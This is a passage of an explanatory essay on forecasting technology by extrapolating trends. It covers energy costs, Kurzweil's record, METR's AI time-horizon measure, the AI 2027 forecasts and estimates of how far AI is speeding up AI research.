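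The modellers didn't intend these projections of solar costs as forecasts, although they inform climate policy. They also built in limits, such as a "floor" below which costs could never fall and a maximum speed at which countries could install panels. In effect, they assumed that the curve would level off before there was evidence that it would. Actual costs have since fallen below several of the floors. A 2010 forecast that used only Wright's law, which relates cost to the number of units produced, came much closer to the 2020 cost than any of the official projections made at the time.

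Way and colleagues used a version of Wright's law with error margins to hindcast the costs of solar panels, wind turbines, batteries and electrolysers (machines that make hydrogen from water). Most actual costs for the first three fell inside the 95% ranges. The electrolyser forecasts were less accurate because the record was short and volatile, but their ranges were wide enough to allow for that.

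In these hindcasts, Way and colleagues predicted only the cost, using the number of units that people actually installed, which a real forecaster would not know. A forecaster in 2000 trying to date the arrival of cheap solar power would also have had to predict how many panels the world would buy. Even for an assumed rate of installation, their 95% range for the cost of solar electricity in 2050 runs from about $2 to $40 per megawatt-hour, a span of more than four halvings.

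Trend models have forecast the costs of six energy technologies more accurately than experts have. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) compared forecasts made in various past years with actual costs in 2019. Some forecasts came from structured surveys of experts, and the others came from four statistical models that extrapolated costs either over time or with the amount of equipment installed. The models' 90% ranges were much more likely than the experts' to contain the actual cost, and their central forecasts were closer for five of the six technologies, according to *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary from CMCC, a research centre involved in the work.

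Both methods were too pessimistic for five of the six technologies. Six is a small sample, none of the forecasts extended more than ten years ahead, and energy technologies tend to improve together. The comparison is therefore good evidence for preferring trends to opinion for solar panels in the 2010s, but weaker evidence for doing so for technology in general.

Experts may do better rating a technology's characteristics than guessing its future cost. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (2026) describes a method in which they rate how complex a technology is and how much each installation needs customising. Researchers then use the record of similar technologies to convert the ratings into a likely rate of improvement. In a test on wind and two kinds of solar power, 83 to 100% of the projected cost ranges overlapped with the observed costs.

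Costs have continued to fall faster than forecasters expected. *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition* (2025) compares battery prices with a database of 1,100 expert forecasts for electric trucks, which predicted about $100 per kilowatt-hour in 2050. Battery packs reached roughly that price in 2024. The paper's own trend, a 28% fall in price with every doubling of cumulative production, gives $27 in 2050. Falling from $100 to $27 takes four doublings, or about six years if production keeps growing by 60% a year. The $27 figure for 2050 therefore makes sense only if production growth slows sharply.

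Forecasts from past trends can also be too pessimistic. Berkeley Lab's *Are We Underestimating the Potential for Wind Energy Cost Reductions* found that onshore wind costs had recently fallen two to four times as much with each doubling of capacity as the long-run trend implied. Experts surveyed in 2015 hadn't expected this either.

### Trends that stopped

In the 1950s and 1960s, forecasters plotted the highest speeds at which people had travelled, and some of their curves pointed to near-light speeds within decades. It's easy to get such a result. Chuck Yeager flew at about 0.3 kilometres per second in 1947, and Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth at nearly 8 in 1961, so the record had doubled about every three years. The speed of light was only 15 doublings away, and by the dating formula people would have reached it in about 2007. Apollo astronauts reached 11 kilometres per second in 1969,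 and no crew has gone much faster since. The speed record for jet aircraft dates from 1976.

Before 1961, the growth in top vehicle speed looked like a sequence of S-curves, with trains, propeller planes, jets and rockets each taking over as gains from the previous one slowed. But nothing replaced the rocket. Doubling a vehicle's speed takes four times the energy, and a rocket also has to lift the fuel it will burn later. Few people had a reason to pay for more speed, either. Airlines found too little demand even for supersonic flight, and Concorde retired in 2003.

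Nuclear power's rapid growth ended for different reasons. In the early 1970s, the International Atomic Energy Agency expected the world to have several thousand gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2000, but it had only about 350. Way and colleagues note that nuclear power was growing about as fast in the 1970s as solar, wind and batteries have grown recently, so the growth curve alone couldn't have distinguished them. They differed in cost, which rose for nuclear power and fell for the newer technologies. This suggests that forecasters should check whether a growing technology is also getting cheaper, although that wouldn't have helped with transport speeds.

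A growth trend in computing has also stopped. The clock speed of personal computers rose from about 5 megahertz in 1981 to 2 gigahertz in 2000, doubling every 2.2 years. At that rate it would have reached 800 gigahertz in 2019, but a high-end desktop that year ran at 3.2 gigahertz. The number of components on a chip kept doubling, so Moore's forecast held.

There was little warning before any of these curves stopped fitting the data. Von Foerster's population curve had fitted nineteen centuries of data, so even a long record doesn't rule out a break.

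### Kurzweil's method and dates

Kurzweil's forecasts have received more outside scrutiny than most. Kurzweil (2010), in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, writes that he began collecting data on technology about thirty years earlier because he thought most inventions fail due to bad timing. He found that the capacity and price-performance of information technologies followed smooth exponential curves, even through wars and depressions, a pattern he calls the "law of accelerating returns".

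Kurzweil expects a succession of S-curves, and he expects the growth rate itself to rise because engineers use each generation of technology to build the next. He applies his law of accelerating returns to any field that has become an "information technology", including medicine since the sequencing of the human genome. He excludes products such as razors, whose blade count went from one to two to four.

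In 2011 Ray Kurzweil extrapolated from the growth of solar power. He said it was doubling every two years and needed only eight more doublings to meet all the world's energy needs, which would take 16 years, or about 20 with rising demand. By 2024, when his forecast implied more than six of those doublings, solar panels supplied about 7% of the world's electricity and a smaller share of its energy. Solar power had grown much more slowly than Kurzweil forecast, though much faster than official projections.

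Kurzweil's best-known forecasts are that a computer will pass the Turing test in 2029, by holding a conversation indistinguishable from a person's, and that the singularity will come in 2045. In 2002 he bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor $20,000 on the Turing test forecast, and he repeated both dates in a 2024 book.

Kurzweil's threshold for 2045 is less clear. In 2005 he wrote that the machine intelligence created in 2045 would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence at the time of writing. In a 2024 interview he spoke of expanding intelligence a millionfold by 2045. These figures may not measure the same thing, but if they do, the threshold has fallen by about ten doublings while the date has stayed the same.

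### Grading Kurzweil

In the late 1990s, Kurzweil made 147 predictions for 2009 in his book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. By his own count, 115 were correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partly correct and three wrong, and he puts his success rate at 86%. He calls a prediction "essentially correct" if he expected it to come true within the next couple of years.

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, asked volunteers to grade the same book's predictions for 2009. *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013) divides them into 172 statements, which the volunteers rated on a five-point scale from true to false. Armstrong later organised a similar exercise for 2019, with 105 statements and 34 volunteers. Luu instead used the list on Wikipedia.

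| Graded by | Predictions | Judged right | How "right" was defined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 147 for 2009 | 86% | Correct or expected within a couple of years |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 172 for 2009 | 42% | True or weakly true |
| A second volunteer group | 172 for 2009 | 30% | True or weakly true |
| Armstrong's 34 volunteers | 105 for 2019 | 24% | True or weakly true |
| Luu | Wikipedia's list, various dates | 7% | Accurate |

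Leniency about dates explains only a small part of the gap for 2009, because Kurzweil's score would still be 78% if the 12 "essentially correct" predictions were counted as wrong.

Most of the gap must come from how people read and counted the predictions. Kurzweil predicted that computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry", and marked this correct because people carried iPods and phones in their pockets. He also predicted that people would typically have at least a dozen computers on and around their bodies. He called this essentially correct, counting office printers and noting that single devices were gaining several processor cores. A stricter reader would mark both false. Kurzweil replies that critics apply today's marketing categories to old predictions. His reply is fair for smartphones but less convincing for printers.

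The score also depends on how predictions are counted. One prediction said that "intelligent roads" would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be conventional. This appears as two statements in Armstrong's list, and the second was almost bound to be true. Many of the predictions depend on each other, so one mistake about displays or chips can make several predictions wrong. Some graders may not have known which products existed.

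People who grade their own forecasts tend to score well. Andy Hines, another futurist, reports in *More on Technological Forecasting Accuracy* that he judged 66% of his forecasts correct and another 22% essentially correct. For the 2009 predictions, the volunteers' scores are probably a better guide than Kurzweil's own, though the volunteers disagreed so widely that any single percentage is doubtful. Armstrong thinks that even 30% is much better than chance for such specific predictions, and concludes that Kurzweil was an acceptable forecaster but a poor judge of his own record.

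Some readers have suggested that Kurzweil is right about what will happen but ten years early. Others think everything takes twice as long as he expects. In a 1999 book, he predicted that a machine would pass the Turing test in 2029. The first correction moves that date to 2039, and the second moves it to 2059. Nobody has properly tested either correction.

### Hardware and its uses

Kurzweil's hardware forecasts have had mixed results, even though his method should work best for hardware, where he has measured curves to extend. He predicted that a top supercomputer would perform 20 quadrillion operations per second by 2009, and IBM's Sequoia reached that speed in 2012. For 2019 he predicted the same speed in a computer costing about $6,000. *Kurzweil's Bad Predictions About 2019* (2019) reports that a high-end Mac costing over $10,000 could perform about 11 trillion operations per second,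 which is more than a thousand times slower.

AI chips come closer, but by Epoch AI's figures, $6,000 spent on them in late 2025 bought about 5 × 10^14 16-bit operations per second, short of Kurzweil's level by a factor of almost 40. With a doubling time of 1.7 years, the same money would buy that level around 2035. The supercomputer forecast was much closer, partly because a government can make up for slow chip improvement by spending more, while performance on a fixed budget of $6,000 depends on the chips alone.

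Moravec's 1998 hardware forecast has done better. Moravec expected $1,000 to buy 10^14 instructions per second in the 2020s, and by the same Epoch AI figures it bought about 9 × 10^13 operations per second in late 2025. The match is rough, because AI chips reach their peak speed only on suitable tasks and need other components. Still, the forecast covered about 20 doublings over more than 25 years and was probably right to within a few years.

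Luu traces Kurzweil's errors to his curve fitting. In one chart of chip progress, Kurzweil added a single point from before silicon chips, which made the fitted curve bend upward, and treated the result as evidence that growth was accelerating. Engineers at the time expected the gains from smaller transistors to shrink. He did something similar with life expectancy, writing in 2001 that it was rising by almost half a year every year and would be rising by more than a year every year within a decade. It actually rose by about 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide.

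A growth curve alone is not enough to predict how people will use technology. Kurzweil predicted that by 2019 most teaching and most meetings would take place remotely. The technology existed, but people preferred to meet in person, and both predictions came true only in 2020, because of the pandemic. Armstrong had told his volunteers to ignore the effects of COVID-19, so they marked these predictions wrong. Every grader also marked several of the predictions about virtual reality false.

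One reader of Armstrong's results argued in 2020 that Kurzweil had overestimated changes in hardware and biology but done much better on software, contrary to the idea that hardware is easier to predict. Speech recognition and live translation had become good enough for everyday use only in the previous few years, and neural networks were in wide use, as he had predicted. The reader doubted that anyone could have predicted this in 1999 by extrapolating the performance of existing translation and speech systems.

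The same could happen with the Turing test. AI has progressed so quickly that Kurzweil's date of 2029 no longer looks early, although cheap hardware is well behind his schedule. Companies made up for the shortfall by spending billions of dollars on computation, which a forecast based on a $1,000 computer doesn't include. If he wins the bet, it will be good evidence for his date but weaker evidence for the curve he based it on.

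### Reviews of many forecasts

Kurzweil is only one, famous forecaster, but researchers have also scored larger sets of forecasts. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, found few such studies and hardly any with horizons over 20 years.

| Study | Forecasts | Years ahead | Test | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albright, 2002 | Technologies for 2000, forecast in 1967 | 33 | Had it happened? | About 80% for computers and communications, under 50% for other fields |
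| Parente and Anderson-Parente, 2011 | 18 statements about mental health care | 30 | Had it happened or not, as predicted? | 72% |
| Fye and colleagues, 2013 | Dated technological events | 1–10 | Did it happen near the predicted year? | 38–39% |
| Fye and colleagues, 2013 | Dated technological events | 11–20 | Did it happen near the predicted year? | 14% |
| Kott and Perconti, 2018 | 81 military technologies for 2020 | About 20–30 | Did a working version exist? | 76% |

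Kott and Perconti found much higher accuracy over 20 to 30 years than Fye and colleagues did over 11 to 20, but much of the difference comes from how they scored the forecasts. Fye and colleagues counted a forecast as successful only if the event happened within 30% of the time horizon on either side of the predicted year, which allows six years either way for an event forecast 20 years ahead. Kott and Perconti asked only whether the technology existed in any developed country by 2020, so a technology that arrived 15 years early counted as a success.

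Kott and Perconti took their forecasts from five sources published between 1991 and 2000, including a novel by an army intelligence officer. Ten senior US Army scientists graded the forecasts. They could give partial credit, and a technology didn't have to be in wide use to count. Kott and Perconti left out forecasts too vague to assess and removed qualifications such as "if sufficient progress is made" from the rest. They also published two years before the forecasts' deadline, which may have lowered the scores by a few points.

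In the same data, 89% of the statements at least pointed to an active and promising area of research, which is useful to a research manager but is little help in predicting dates.

Albright found that information technologies were easier to forecast than physical ones, and so did Kott and Perconti. In Kott and Perconti's study of military forecasts, statements about sensors, electronic warfare and command systems averaged 87% accuracy, while those about weapons, armour and vehicles averaged 65%. Albright suggested that the trends in computing and communications were already visible in 1967, which made accurate long-term forecasts possible. Kott and Perconti think the reasons are far from obvious and may include how mature each technology was.

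The best direct evidence on methods comes from Fye and colleagues, who examined nine features of each forecast and found that only the method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026). Forecasts were more accurate when they used quantitative rather than qualitative methods and when they covered shorter periods. Together with the energy studies, this fairly strongly supports using measured trends to forecast up to about ten years ahead. It doesn't show that trends keep their advantage over thirty years, because Fye and colleagues excluded forecasts of more than 20 years as outliers.

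A success rate also depends on how hard the forecasts were. Luu gives the economist Bryan Caplan a score of 100%, mostly for betting against other people's unlikely predictions. In the mental health study, forecasters expected nine developments to happen and nine not to, and were right about 13 of the 18. Someone tossing a coin would do at least that well about one time in twenty.

### Forecasts of fifty years or more

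The transitions that Gillings and colleagues and Lingam and colleagues describe are about a century away, and no scored collection of forecasts covers a horizon nearly that long. The longest in the table is 33 years. Kott and Perconti mention one fifty-year forecast, Isaac Asimov's 1964 description of life in 2014. Journalists praised its accuracy, but Kott and Perconti knew of no one who had scored it systematically. In 1909, Henry Adams forecast infinite progress more than a century ahead, in 2025, but it did not happen.

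The forecasts people remember are also a biased sample. Moore's law became famous because it held, and few people would know Asimov's essay if it had been wrong. Notorious failures survive too, but most old forecasts have disappeared, so those that remain are a poor guide to how often forecasts succeed. Luu tried to avoid this bias by starting from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, and everyone on it whose predictions he could judge had a poor record. To find accurate forecasters for comparison, he had to pick people from memory, which brought the bias back.

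The choice of technologies has the same problem. Way and colleagues point out that the vast majority of technologies have stayed at roughly the same cost after inflation. Oil, coal and gas cost about the same as they did 140 years ago, and capturing carbon dioxide has become no cheaper in 50 years of commercial use. A fair test of century-long extrapolation would need a list of the curves people were extending around 1925, including the ones that soon went flat, but nobody has compiled such a list.

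## What do the shorter doubling times in AI imply?

Trend forecasts have done best over periods of about ten years or less. A technology that doubles every two years doubles only five times in ten years, but some measures of AI double every few months, so a forecast across twenty doublings can still fall within that period. The best-known of these measures is the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced it in March 2025.

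### How METR measures a time horizon

METR measures the length of a task by timing people, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who have about five years of experience on average, and gives them the same instructions as the AI. About four people attempt a typical task, and its length is the geometric mean of the times taken by those who succeed. For 29% of the 228 tasks in the version of the task set METR used for most of 2026, it had no reliable times and relied on an expert's estimate.

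An AI then attempts each task, normally six times, and a program checks the results. For each AI, METR fits a logistic curve:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log2(t)

Here p is the probability of success and t is the time the task takes a person. α is higher for more capable AIs, and β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At a success rate of 50% the left side is zero, so the time horizon is 2^(α/β).

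Finally, METR plots the horizons of the leading models on a logarithmic scale against their release dates and fits a straight line to get the doubling time.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a person, and AIs usually finish these tasks several times faster. The 50% success rate at that length is an average, and an AI does some two-hour tasks much more reliably than others. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

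### From seven months to 3.6

METR has published several doubling times, which cover different tasks and years.

| Published | Tasks | Models released | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 170 | 2019–2025 | about 7 months |
| January 2026 | 228, with older estimates for the earliest models | 2019–2025 | 196 days |
| January 2026 | 228 | since 2023 | 131 days (4.3 months) |
| January 2026 | 228 | since 2024 | 89 days (2.9 months) |
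| November 2026 | Larger set with much longer tasks | Up to recent models such as GPT-6 Astra | about 3.6 months |

The fall in the doubling time from seven months to 4.3 months is not clear evidence of a sharp acceleration, because about half of it came from leaving out the early models and half from the change of tasks. For the whole period, METR got 196 days with both the old tasks and the new ones. For models since 2023, the old tasks gave 165 days and the new ones 131. The new tasks made the trend line steeper by lowering the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 57% and 35% and raising GPT-5's by 55%.

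Leaving out early models is reasonable if growth did speed up. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Epoch AI also found acceleration in three measures of AI capability, but all three were mostly about programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in those fields, so companies can train models by trial and error (reinforcement learning). Progress in other fields may not have sped up as much.

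One analysis of the January figures, *METR Time Horizons*, predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizable share of spending on computation. Growth hadn't slowed by November, when METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

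### From a week of work to a year

A working week is about 40 hours and a working year about 2,000, so the gap between them is log2(50), or 5.6 doublings. The table gives the waits from November 2026 for a month's work, a year's work and a 40-year career at each of the three rates.

| Length of task | Gap in doublings | At 7 months per doubling | At 4.3 months | At 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
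| One month | 2.1 | 14 months | 9 months | 7 months |
| One year | 5.6 | 40 months (early 2030) | 24 months (late 2028) | 20 months (mid-2028) |
| A 40-year career | 11 | 77 months (2033) | 47 months (2030) | 39 months (early 2030) |

The choice of doubling time changes the date when the horizon reaches a year's work by less than two years. Because so few doublings remain, errors in the starting level matter too. If the true horizon today is 10 hours instead of 40, reaching a year's work takes two more doublings, which add 7 to 14 months.

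A forecast by Cotra, who now works at METR, shows how fast the trend can overtake a careful estimate. She made it in mid-January 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. She raised her median to 24 hours in case progress had sped up, and gave 15 and 40 hours as her 20th and 80th percentiles.

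About five weeks later, METR published its estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. When Cotra revisited her forecast in early March, the estimate was about 12 hours, which meant that more than half of the doublings she had expected for the whole year had already happened. She judged her forecast much too conservative. The latest horizon, about 40 hours, is at her 80th percentile. But a forecast of this kind can be badly wrong about the length of the horizon and still be close on the date. The difference between 24 and 40 hours is only three quarters of a doubling, or less than three months of progress at the current rate.

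The 12-hour figure was also very uncertain, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Opus 4.6 could already do most of METR's tasks, and few were long enough to show where it failed. Only five of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more had measured human times. In May, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, so it needed longer tasks.

### Can the measure be trusted?

METR assumes that each doubling of a task's length makes it harder for an AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) tested this in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* by reanalysing the results of 26 AIs on METR's 228 tasks, replacing the straight line in the logistic formula with a flexible curve. Difficulty hardly rose with length for tasks of between two and 30 minutes, but rose roughly as METR assumed for shorter and longer tasks. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute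 one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

The flat stretch mainly affects models from the GPT-4 era. For the most capable AIs, the new curve and METR's nearly coincide. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each AI's general ability directly, and after rescaling, these scores matched METR's horizons almost perfectly. They don't dispute the exponential trend, but they warn that nobody knows whether difficulty will keep rising at the same pace for tasks that take weeks or months. Even if progress in AI continued as before, the horizon would jump if difficulty levelled off over those tasks and grow more slowly if it rose steeply.

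The human times are a further source of error. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the trend while allowing for failed attempts, small numbers of testers and guessed times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were less robust. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would change them by a factor of 2.3 either way. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, or a little over four months at the latest rate.

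ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR gave harder tasks to stronger people. If it did, the recorded times for long tasks are too short compared with those for easy tasks, and horizons have been growing even faster than METR estimates.

METR's own modelling choices have smaller effects. A correction it described in March 2026 lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and changed older models' horizons less (METR, 2026).

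Extrapolating the trend is harder to defend than measuring it. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Jonas Moss fitted four kinds of growth curve to the January data. All four fitted equally well, but their forecasts were very different. METR prefers an exponential because it fitted the models released up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola did. That is good evidence against those two curves, but it doesn't rule out milder acceleration or a slowdown that hasn't started yet.

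A more basic objection is also that no measure of AI capability has a true scale. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* contrasts existing measures with temperature, where each extra degree means the same amount of warming. An extra benchmark point or doubling of task length has no such fixed meaning. This is a strong objection to the claim that AI is "improving exponentially" in general. It matters less for estimating when AI will complete tasks of a given length, because the threshold is in the same units as the measurements.

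### Judgement and real work

Unlike most work, METR's original tasks were self-contained and had answers that a program could check. METR found that AIs did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of running automatic tests.

The November update therefore included tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both tasks are relevant to automating AI research, because researchers have to decide what is worth testing and whether an argument is sound. But these are only two kinds of task, and one round of tests can't show how quickly models are improving at them.

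Company data also suggest that AIs do much worse on real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared METR's trend with data from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs inside those companies. Naam converted from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score, and estimated that METR's 80% horizon would have been 26.7 hours in September. By his estimates, that was 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). Naam also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon lengthened much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

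One of Naam's three objections to his own argument is that ECI may not be the right measure to convert from. The 26.7 hours does look high for an 80% horizon, since METR's 50% horizon for the latest models is about 40 hours and 80% horizons are normally several times shorter. METR's 80% horizons are themselves doubtful. METR (2026) acknowledges that its curve has too few parameters to estimate them separately, and Moss thinks they are wrong by an order of magnitude.

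Another objection is that some of the tasks people hand to AIs may be impossible. If 15% were, an AI would have to complete 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. The 80% horizon would then be very short even for an excellent AI, while the 50% horizon would change much less. The last objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Naam replies that Anthropic hasn't published comparable data, so nobody outside the company can check.

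For forecasting, it matters most whether the gap is fixed or growing. A fixed 133-fold gap is about seven doublings, which at 3.6 months each delays any threshold by about two years. A growing gap means that the doubling time for real work is longer, which lengthens the entire wait for a threshold. Naam's evidence that the gap is growing covers only June to October at one company, so it is weaker than his evidence that the gap exists.

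### AI 2027 and its grades

The best-known forecast to use time horizons is AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. In it, AI takes over all coding early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent, far beyond human ability, by the end of that year. The forecast behind the scenario included a model that extended METR's trend to the time horizon of a "superhuman coder".

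The blogger titotal criticised this model in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025). The model gave substantial weight to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the curve reaches infinity in less than four years, whatever the starting horizon. titotal found the arguments for this curve weak and pointed out that a graph the group had shared didn't match the model.

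Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their group's predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and found that, by their measures, AI was progressing at about 65% of the predicted pace. In July, with more data, they put it at about 75%. OpenAI's annualised revenue exceeded the forecast, reaching about $20 billion rather than $18 billion, but progress on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, fell short. The scenario had the best score rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%.

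Time horizons grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the original model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve on the publicly shared graph, which Lifland and Kokotajlo say contained an error. The close match with the model doesn't answer titotal's main criticism, because less than a year of data can't show whether each doubling time is 10% shorter than the last.

AI 2027 forecast that the change from automated coding to superintelligence would run from the start of 2027 to the end, which were 21 and 33 months away when it appeared. If progress is slower than forecast, dividing those waits by the fraction of the forecast pace gives new dates. At 65% of the pace, the waits become 32 and 51 months, so the change would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 75%, it would run from August 2027 to December 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computation and staff to slow,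 so in February they moved the 65% dates to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

### Forecasting without time horizons

By August 2026, the group no longer wanted to rely on time horizons alone. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain that nobody knows which horizon would be enough for an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. They weren't sure that any finite horizon would be enough. People also disagreed about whether horizons would grow faster than exponentially, and the answer greatly affected the predicted dates.

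They added two other measures, AI companies' revenue and coding uplift, which is how many times faster engineers work with AI. Uplift has a clearer threshold. Kokotajlo's central estimates in the simplest version were a present uplift of 2, a threshold of 20, and a doubling time of five months for the part above 1. The dating formula then gives

5 months × log2((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) ≈ 21 months

or May 2028.

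The weak point of this estimate is the present level of uplift. An Anthropic staff survey in April found an average uplift of 4, which would move the date to September 2027. A METR study found 1.04 to 1.2, although METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Starting from 1.04 gives a date in spring 2030. By contrast, raising the threshold from 20 to 32 adds less than four months. Using uplift as the measure therefore makes the choice of threshold matter less, but makes the starting level harder to determine.

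The three methods gave similar dates, which the group found mildly reassuring. The forecasters themselves agreed much less.

| Published | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AI automates all coding | Early 2027 in the scenario |
| February 2026 | AI automates all coding | Kokotajlo 2029, Lifland early 2030s |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | Kokotajlo November 2027, Halstead January 2029, Lifland January 2030 |
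| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027, according to all the forecasters |

The August dates are medians. Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance that an Automated Coder would arrive by April 2030, while Lifland gave a 90% chance that it would arrive by October 2070. They used the same model and data, so most of that forty-year difference comes from judgement.

The November milestone, a Superhuman AI Researcher, is also more demanding than the earlier ones. It is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. Only three months earlier, Kokotajlo, who expects the fastest progress, had given even odds of reaching it before 2029. His forecast changed mainly because of a report on Anthropic.

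### How far is AI speeding up AI research?

In November 2026, METR published an assessment of research at Anthropic. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably caused most of the acceleration. METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration.

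Part of the evidence is a benchmark index of Anthropic's models. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, but that METR had no decisive evidence of the cause. Scores rising twice as fast doesn't show that research is going twice as fast, since a point may be easier to gain at one level of the index than at another.

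Outsiders can check little of the rest. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep other developers from using it. Much of that evidence was also open to several interpretations. METR had unusually good access, so its conclusion still deserves more weight than a company's own claim.

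In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) started from METR's central estimate that the pace of progress had doubled and its guess that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. They concluded that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November. Either the model was badly wrong or METR's estimate is too high. At the bottom of METR's range, AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of only about 1.2.

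They then tried several simple extrapolations. Extending the recent trend in AIs' research judgement gave July or September 2027 for a Superhuman AI Researcher, extending Anthropic's own figures for how much of its research AI performs gave late 2027, and using self-reported uplift gave mid-2028. When they kept only the runs of their full model that matched a 1.7-fold effect, the median was February 2027. These results aren't independent, because they draw heavily on the same evidence from one company.

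Cotra (2026) calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that, by naive extrapolation, AI would reach superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Whether it compounds depends on how quickly further improvements get harder to find, and one year of faster progress is not enough evidence to tell.

A changing doubling time has a limited effect on when nearby thresholds are reached. The table starts from a horizon of 40 hours and a first doubling that takes 3.6 months.

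| Each doubling compared with the one before | Wait for a year's work | Wait for a 40-year career |
|---|---|---|
| 20% shorter | 13 months | 16 months |
| 10% shorter | 16 months | 25 months |
| The same | 20 months | 39 months |
| 10% longer | 26 months | 66 months |
| 20% longer | 32 months | 115 months |

If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, AI can do year-long tasks only four months earlier than it would at a constant doubling time. Over 51 doublings, the same shrinkage made digital storage match all DNA a century earlier. For AI, the slower cases change the dates more than the faster ones do.

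Halving METR's 3.6-month doubling time to account for a doubling in research speed would also be a mistake. The figure already comes partly from models developed during that speed-up, so halving it would count much of the acceleration twice.

### What happens to the century?

At seven months per doubling, a century contains 171 doublings, and at 3.6 months it contains 333. No threshold in human working time is nearly that many doublings away. Even an absurdly high threshold, a single task requiring a century of full-time work from eight billion people, is only 45 doublings above a working week. The horizon would cover those doublings in about 26 years at the slower rate and 14 at the faster one.

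Time horizons therefore can't support a date a century from now unless growth slows drastically or stops. Either could happen, since clock speeds stopped rising with little warning and spending on AI can't keep growing at its present rate for long. But a forecaster who expects a century's delay has to explain what will cause it. Lifland's 90% date of 2070 shows that someone can take the recent data seriously and still allow for several decades before the transition.

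The shorter doubling times in AI don't directly change the forecast for when digital storage will overtake DNA. The world's storage capacity still takes several years to double, however quickly AIs learn to write software. AI could bring the date forward by helping to invent much denser storage, but time horizons don't measure progress towards such an invention.

The threshold remains the hardest input to justify. METR warns that even an eight-hour horizon wouldn't mean that AI could automate all jobs, because the tasks METR uses resemble work a new hire could do without knowing the project, while most jobs also involve other people and goals that no program can score. A year-long horizon would have the same limits. Reliability also matters, since a company might accept a 50% chance of success when the result is easy to check, but not when a failure could shut down a factory.

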